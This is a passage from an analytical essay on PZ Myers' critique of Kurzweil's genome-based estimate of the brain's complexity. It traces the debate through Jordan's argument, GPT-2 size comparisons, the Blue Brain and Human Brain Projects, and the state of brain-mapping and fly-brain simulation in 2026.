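Some of Myers' online critics doubted that copying a brain would require capturing a delicate physical state, since people have recovered after their hearts stopped in the cold. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients generally wake with their memories. So long-term memory doesn't depend on uninterrupted electrical activity. It might still depend on longer-lasting molecular changes that survive the cooling but that a scan would miss.

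In the comments, Myers gave a better reason for his demand. He said that someone could study what goes into and comes out of a brain region, such as the nucleus accumbens, and model how the tissue processes it without knowing what every molecule was doing. Myers said this molecular detail would be needed to copy the brain by brute force, without understanding its components. This is a large concession compared with what he wrote about RHEB in 2010. His critics noticed that it also skips an obvious middle course, in which researchers could learn how each type of neuron responds, then scan a brain for the types and connections. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap proposed a similar approach that required understanding the components and how they interact, but not how the whole brain produces intelligence.

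Myers was wrong to object that running a simulated brain faster would disrupt it because neurons depend on precise timing. A commenter called Andrew G. replied that the timing is part of the simulation. If one simulated neuron fires 5 milliseconds after another, the gap is still 5 milliseconds of simulated time, even if a faster computer gets through it sooner. Myers answered that the brain would be in a sensory deprivation tank without a sped-up model of the whole universe. Carl Shulman, another commenter, pointed out that a virtual environment much smaller than a universe could be sped up by the same factor. The speed-up is therefore coherent, although Myers was right that the simulation would need a body and surroundings, and a sped-up brain couldn't hold an ordinary conversation with someone outside.

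### Jordan's argument for ignoring the biology

On 11 September 2010 the blogger E. W. Jordan tried to settle the original quarrel by changing the goal. Jordan (2010), in *Complexity of Intelligence*, agreed with Myers that a working brain simulation would probably take more than 50 million bytes. But people working on AI wanted intelligence, Jordan wrote, and had no need to simulate a brain to get it. The argument goes like this:

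1. Some of the information-processing systems that DNA can build are intelligent, and so are some of the programs that a computer can run.
2. The rarer the intelligent ones are in either collection, the more information it takes to pick one out. If one program in 2<sup>*n*</sup> works, picking it out takes about *n* bits.
3. DNA can pick out an intelligent system with about 50 million bytes.
4. Unless DNA is specially suited to intelligence, a computer program should need about the same amount or less.
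5. DNA is specially suited to folding proteins and copying itself, because cells couldn't exist otherwise. Intelligence isn't a basic requirement of cells, so there is no reason to expect a similar advantage.
6. A program of 50 million bytes or less can therefore very probably match the brain's abilities.

This argument is better than the one in the press report, but it supports a different claim. The report was about simulating the brain, and Myers was answering that. Jordan's version fits Kurzweil's later letter better.

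The fourth step is the weakest. Like some of Kurzweil's other defenders, Jordan had no measurement to support it and relied on the lack of any known difference between DNA and computer code. That lack justifies only a wide range of estimates. Jordan wrote that the count already includes evolution's work because all of it ends up in DNA, but the count leaves out the cell's chemistry, as Kurzweil's did. However, evolution did not optimize for the shortest possible genome, so a much shorter program may exist. Jordan's conclusion is plausible, but "overwhelmingly probable" is too strong.

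Jordan's change of goal also gives up something that matters to people who want to copy a person. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer.

### What AI systems have tested

By 2026, AI systems built without simulating a brain could write large computer programs and prove theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. Their artificial neurons do simple arithmetic and have no counterpart to RHEB or FABP7. Jordan was therefore right to distinguish matching the brain's abilities from simulating it, at least for a wide range of intellectual work. The success of these systems doesn't count against Myers' doubts about simulating real brain tissue, because they don't attempt it.

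It is harder to say whether they support the figure of 50 million bytes. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is small enough for an easy comparison. The programmer Andrej Karpathy later published llm.c, which includes a program of about 1,000 lines of C for training the smallest version of GPT-2. That version has 124 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts. At four bytes each, they take up about 500 million bytes, ten times Kurzweil's figure for the compressed genome. The program is some tens of thousands of bytes, so the weights are roughly 10,000 times larger.

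Kurzweil was estimating the size of the brain's design before learning, so it is fairer to compare his estimate with the training program, which is far smaller than his limit. On an ordinary processor, the short program is much too slow for a full training run, but a longer version for graphics chips does the same job. So a short design can produce something large and complicated if it has enough to learn from.

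However, Karpathy's reproduction of the small GPT-2 model used about 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, whereas a child hears something like 100 million words by the early teens. People wrote most of that training text, so it already contained many products of human intelligence. Even with this training, the small GPT-2 is weak by the standards of 2026, and stronger models need more elaborate training. To test Kurzweil's estimate properly, someone would have to write a program of under 50 million bytes that could learn as much as a child does from a child's experience.

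## How was the critique used in disputes over brain-simulation dates and projects?

Myers' critique appeared mostly in blog posts and comment threads about when someone would simulate a brain. Myers also reused parts of it against the Human Brain Project, a European research programme that began in 2013. Neuroscientists criticized that project on similar grounds, apparently independently of him. By then the debate had largely moved from the size of the genome to how much people knew about the brain and how fast they were learning the rest, and Kurzweil's case was weaker on these questions.

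### Seven doublings and a penny

In his open letter, Kurzweil used the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the whole human DNA sequence, as his example of exponential progress. He wrote that halfway through its planned 15 years, the project had read only 1 percent of the sequence, and sceptics were calling it a failure. But its output was doubling every year, so it needed only seven more doublings to pass 100 percent, and by his account it finished seven years later.

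Myers answered that "exponential" isn't a magic word. He wrote that if he put a penny in the bank today, he wouldn't have a million dollars in 20 years. Even if the bank doubled his money every year, he would have 2<sup>20</sup> cents, or about $10,500, after 20 years, and he would pass $1 million only at the 27th doubling. At 5 percent interest, which is also exponential growth, he would have less than three cents after 20 years.

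A dollar that doubles every year grows to more than a million dollars in 20 years, so a forecast based on doubling depends on the starting amount as well as the growth rate. Kurzweil knew both for the genome, because anyone could count how many of its letters the project had read. Nobody has a similar measure of how much of the brain we understand. Myers asked why Kurzweil hadn't said 5 years, or 50, and accused him of choosing dates so distant that nobody would remember to check them. The accusation is unfair, since Kurzweil has kept to roughly the same date for many years and has graded his own forecasts in public.

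Novella objected that some problems get harder as work on them advances. As an illustration, *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* imagined a technology in which each 1 percent improvement is ten times harder than the last. Tools that double in power every year take about 3.3 years to become ten times better, so even with exponentially improving tools, the technology would improve by only 1 percent every 3.3 years. His real example, speech recognition, has not held up well, because neural networks sharply cut its error rates within a few years. A new method can suddenly make a hard problem much easier, but nobody can predict when that will happen.

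In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil wrote that the resolution of noninvasive brain scanners was doubling about every twelve months. Nineteen such doublings would have made scans about 500,000 times sharper by 2024. In the "Machines of Loving Grace" chapter of *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker wrote that the best noninvasive scans of living human brains in 2024 were not appreciably better than those of 2000.

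Kurzweil said in 2024 that safety concerns had slowed work on brain-computer interfaces, and that simulated brains might soon let engineers develop these devices without testing them on people. Becker objects that nobody could build the simulation without brain scans. His argument about hardware is less convincing, because he estimates that a personal computer performs about a trillion operations a second, a hundred times below Kurzweil's lowest estimate for the brain, but a high-end gaming graphics card performs about a hundred trillion.

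### Markram's ten years

Henry Markram, an experimental neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, made the boldest promise about brain simulation. He launched the Blue Brain Project there in 2005, after the institute installed an IBM supercomputer. According to Waldrop's *$1.3B 'Brain in a Box' Project Faces Skepticism* (2012), Markram's team drew on some 20,000 experiments to model the cortex of a rat. They had modeled a single neuron by the end of 2005, a column of about 10,000 neurons by 2008, and 100 connected columns, or roughly a million neurons, by early 2012. Each model neuron had realistic branches and ion channels, the pores that control a neuron's electrical activity.

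Markram made his forecast that "we can do it in 10 years" at TED Global in 2009. A year later, a commenter called Brain 2045 used it against Myers, posting the same message twice under Myers' second post. The commenter linked to Markram's lectures and described him as someone who "probably knows something about the complexity of the brain".

This was a fair answer to Myers' sneer about noisemakers who know nothing of the relevant fields, since Markram had helped to show that the strength of a connection between neurons depends on the timing of their signals. But he was an awkward ally for Kurzweil, because he thought that a modeller who left out the biological detail could never be sure that the model's behaviour had anything to do with the brain. That is close to what Myers had said about proteins. Markram agreed with Kurzweil's side only about how fast the work would go, and his knowledge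 of neurons did little to help him predict that.

At about the same time, the journalist John Horgan attacked the pledge in *Artificial brains are imminent...not!*, a Scientific American piece answering Terrence Sejnowski, the neuroscientist who had endorsed Kurzweil's million lines of code. Markram had accused an IBM researcher, Dharmendra Modha, of "mass deception" for calling a much simpler simulation a cat brain. Horgan replied that Markram's own simulation had no senses and controlled no body either, and that neuroscientists didn't know what a simulation should include or leave out. Myers had made much the same complaint, but Horgan doesn't mention him.

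### Myers on the Human Brain Project

Markram then proposed the Human Brain Project, which would combine everything known about the human brain in one simulation. Waldrop reports that other neuroscientists strongly criticised the proposal at a meeting in Bern in January 2012. Kevan Martin, of the Institute for Neuroinformatics in Zurich, pointed out that the simulated rat cortex produced almost no interesting behaviour. His colleague Rodney Douglas worried that one man's project would take money from people with other ideas. The European Union chose the project anyway. It began in October 2013, with €1.2 billion planned over ten years, according to BioMed Central's *Building the Brain* (2014).

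The dispute peaked on 7 July 2014, when neuroscientists published an open letter to the European Commission threatening to boycott the Human Brain Project unless an independent panel reviewed it. The philosophers Haueis and Slaby count more than 750 eventual signatories. One grievance was that the project's leaders had cut experimental cognitive neuroscience from the core programme.

Myers (2014) joined in the same day with *What are you going to simulate?*, calling the plan madness because nobody was close to simulating even a fruit fly's brain. He expected the simulation to fail because its builders didn't know what they were supposed to be simulating. He preferred many small research groups to one huge project while scientists were still exploring. He also blamed futurists who thought a big enough computer would be just like a brain. The post doesn't mention Kurzweil or the genome, but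 it repeats his 2010 complaint about missing knowledge.

Myers supported his criticism with two quotations from the *Guardian*, by scientists who were not relying on his authority. Peter Dayan, who directed the computational neuroscience unit at University College London, called the larger simulation "radically premature". Alexandre Pouget of Geneva University, who had signed the letter, called the whole thing an IT project. Myers also wrongly included $3 billion of proposed American spending. The American programme, the BRAIN Initiative, was mainly meant to develop tools for recording and controlling neurons.

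Some of Myers' commenters thought he had fallen for the publicity. One, who had heard Markram speak in Portugal, said the real purpose was to check whether published findings fitted together well enough to produce working tissue. Another, who knew a scientist on the project, said the human brain was just the sales pitch. A third replied by quoting the project's website, which gave the first objective as simulating the mouse brain "and ultimately the human brain". The third commenter had the stronger argument, because even if the human brain was only a sales pitch, it was fair for Myers to criticise a goal the project advertised.

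Myers returned to the subject in 2015, when a team led by Jeff Lichtman at Harvard reconstructed every cell and synapse in 1,500 cubic micrometres of mouse cortex, about one part in 300 million of a mouse's brain. In *Reconstructing a brain* (Myers 2015), he praised the work and used it to mock people who expected to upload their minds soon. He noted that osmium tetroxide, the chemical that fixed the tissue, preserves the shapes of cells but destroys much molecular information. Kenneth Hayworth, who co-wrote the team's paper, was much more hopeful than Myers about preserving brains.

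Myers' post quotes researchers who found that they couldn't predict connections just by seeing where axons and dendrites (a neuron's output and input branches) overlap. They called such prediction "a central premise of the Human Brain Project". That description is a little too sweeping, because Blue Brain's modellers started from places where branches came close together but then removed many of the candidate connections to match measurements from real tissue.

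### Who cited Myers?

The clearest citation of Myers in discussion of the Human Brain Project is in a 2014 blog post, *filling black hole in brain research*. The post quotes his fruit fly remark and agrees with it, then proposes studying how animal brains evolved and offers a theory of intelligence based on an abandoned computing project. A user of the forum LessWrong had earlier reposted Myers' attack on whole brain emulation under the title *PZ Myers on the Infeasibility of Whole Brain Emulation*. Neither post had any visible effect on the Human Brain Project.

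The formal critics don't cite Myers. Schierwagen (2018), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, makes a more radical argument than Myers did. He argues that researchers can rebuild a brain from its parts only if the parts work roughly the same way alone as they do together. Blue Brain treated the cortical column as such a part, but columns differ between species, and nobody has found the basic computation a column is supposed to perform. Schierwagen concludes that the brain can't be decomposed and that reverse engineering must fail.

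The evidence about columns is a good reason to doubt Kurzweil's picture of one module repeated a billion times, but the conclusion is too strong. If taking a brain apart destroyed everything that mattered, it would be surprising that the fly-brain simulations succeeded, since they treat neurons as separate parts. Myers himself expected reverse engineering to be slow and never said it was impossible.

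*How Blue is the Sky?* (Frégnac, 2021), a review of both European projects in the journal *eNeuro*, is closer to Myers' complaints. Frégnac compares Markram's ten-year deadline to Kurzweil's prophecy of the Singularity. He thinks the genome project succeeded because its technology could plainly do the job, whereas the brain projects had no equally clear test of success. Realistic-looking waves of activity don't provide one, because much simpler models also produce them. His 62 references include Kurzweil's 2005 book but nothing by Myers.

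Myers also does not appear in the text of Becker's chapter or in Scientific American's *The Fading Dream of the Computer Brain*, by Noah Hutton, who spent ten years filming Blue Brain. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung asked Hutton how anybody would know whether a simulated pattern of activity was right or wrong. Hutton had no answer, and a junior scientist on the project later told him that nobody could ever know the right kind of variability. Seung's question is a sharper form of Myers' question about what to simulate. Some of these critics may have read Myers' blog, but neuroscientists had many reasons of their own to doubt Markram, so their arguments are best treated as parallel to Myers'.

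### What did the projects deliver?

Markram replied that the critics had misunderstood what he was building. Neuroscientists publish 60,000 papers a year, he said in Bern, each about one small part of the brain, and somebody had to put the results together. In a 2011 interview that Frégnac quotes, he said the product would be "far more boring" than the public hoped. Scientists would book half a day on it to test a hypothesis, as they book time on a telescope. *What will the billion dollar brain projects do?*, a 2013 LessWrong post, relays a blunter version of this defence, which calls the promise to simulate a complete brain nonsense but expects data sharing to transform neuroscience.

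The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023, after spending about €600 million. Markram had lost his place in its leadership in 2015, when the board dissolved the three-man executive committee. The project left behind EBRAINS, an online collection of brain atlases, data and simulation software; computers with brain-inspired chips; and personalised brain models that surgeons were testing for epilepsy operations. It did not simulate a human brain, so Myers was right about the main goal, but he was wrong to call the spending an exercise in futility. It is hard to say whether neuroscientists would have got more from the same money in small grants, because nobody tested the alternative.

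Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024, and the non-profit Open Brain Institute took over its models and software. Blue Brain's record is a good test of the penny argument. Between 2008 and early 2012, the number of neurons it simulated doubled about every seven months. At that rate, its simulations would have reached the size of a human brain by about 2022. But the team's later model of a region of rat cortex had 4.2 million neurons, only about two doublings more than in 2012. Frégnac reports that by 2021 the project's official end-point had moved to 2050.

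### Where brain simulation stands in 2026

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, according to Gawrylewski, in *The brain, solved*. Researchers have already run a simulation with that many neurons, but they didn't have a map of how the neurons connect:

| Simulation | Neurons | Source of the wiring | Detail of each neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain, Fudan University, 2024 | 86 billion | Estimates from MRI scans | Very simple |
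| Mouse cortex, Allen Institute and Japanese partners, 2025 | About 10 million | Statistics from many mice | Branches and ion channels |
| Fruit fly brain, Eon Systems, 2026 | 139,255 | Map of one fly's synapses | Very simple |

The fly simulation is the smallest of the three but the only one whose wiring comes from a map of an individual brain. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes how Eon, a company in San Francisco, connected the simulation to a simulated body that walks and grooms. Each neuron adds up its inputs, which leak away over time, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The model has about 50 million synapses, but their strengths never change, so the fly can't learn. The map also leaves out the nerve cord, which contains most of the circuits that move a fly's legs, so other software has to turn the brain's output into steps.

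A newer map fills that gap. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain, and Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports over 166,000 neurons in the brain and nerve cord together. Myers was right in 2014 that nobody could simulate a fly's brain, but about ten years later researchers had made a useful start. Hundreds of people worked on the fly maps, rather than the small exploratory groups he recommended, though they concentrated on a brain small enough to map completely.

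There is now a baseline of the kind Myers asked for, though only for mapping the brain, not for understanding it. In 2025 an American consortium published a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with some 500 million synapses. That is about 19 doublings from the tiny volume Lichtman's team had reconstructed ten years earlier. A human brain is roughly another 20 doublings away, so at the same pace a complete map would arrive around 2035. The estimate is optimistic, because people had checked the tiny volume much more thoroughly than the large one, and two data points are weak evidence of a trend. Better AI for tracing neurons might speed things up. But even this exponential projection, of the kind Kurzweil uses, puts a complete map several years after the end of the 2020s.

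A map also doesn't explain how a brain works. Biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but by 2025 nobody had turned it into a simulation that reproduced most of the worm's behaviour. Kurzweil's deadline for understanding the brain's basic principles is harder to judge because the goal is vague.

Kurzweil's separate forecast, that AI would match people at everything by 2029, looks much better in 2026 than it did in 2010. Becker ended his discussion of it with a 2024 warning that another slump in AI might be near, but none has come. Progress in AI, however, does little to bring a human brain simulation closer. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (November 2026) reported a new plan to model the human brain, which some already doubted. The scientists expect to spend five years collecting the data, so they would still be collecting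 it when Kurzweil's date passed.
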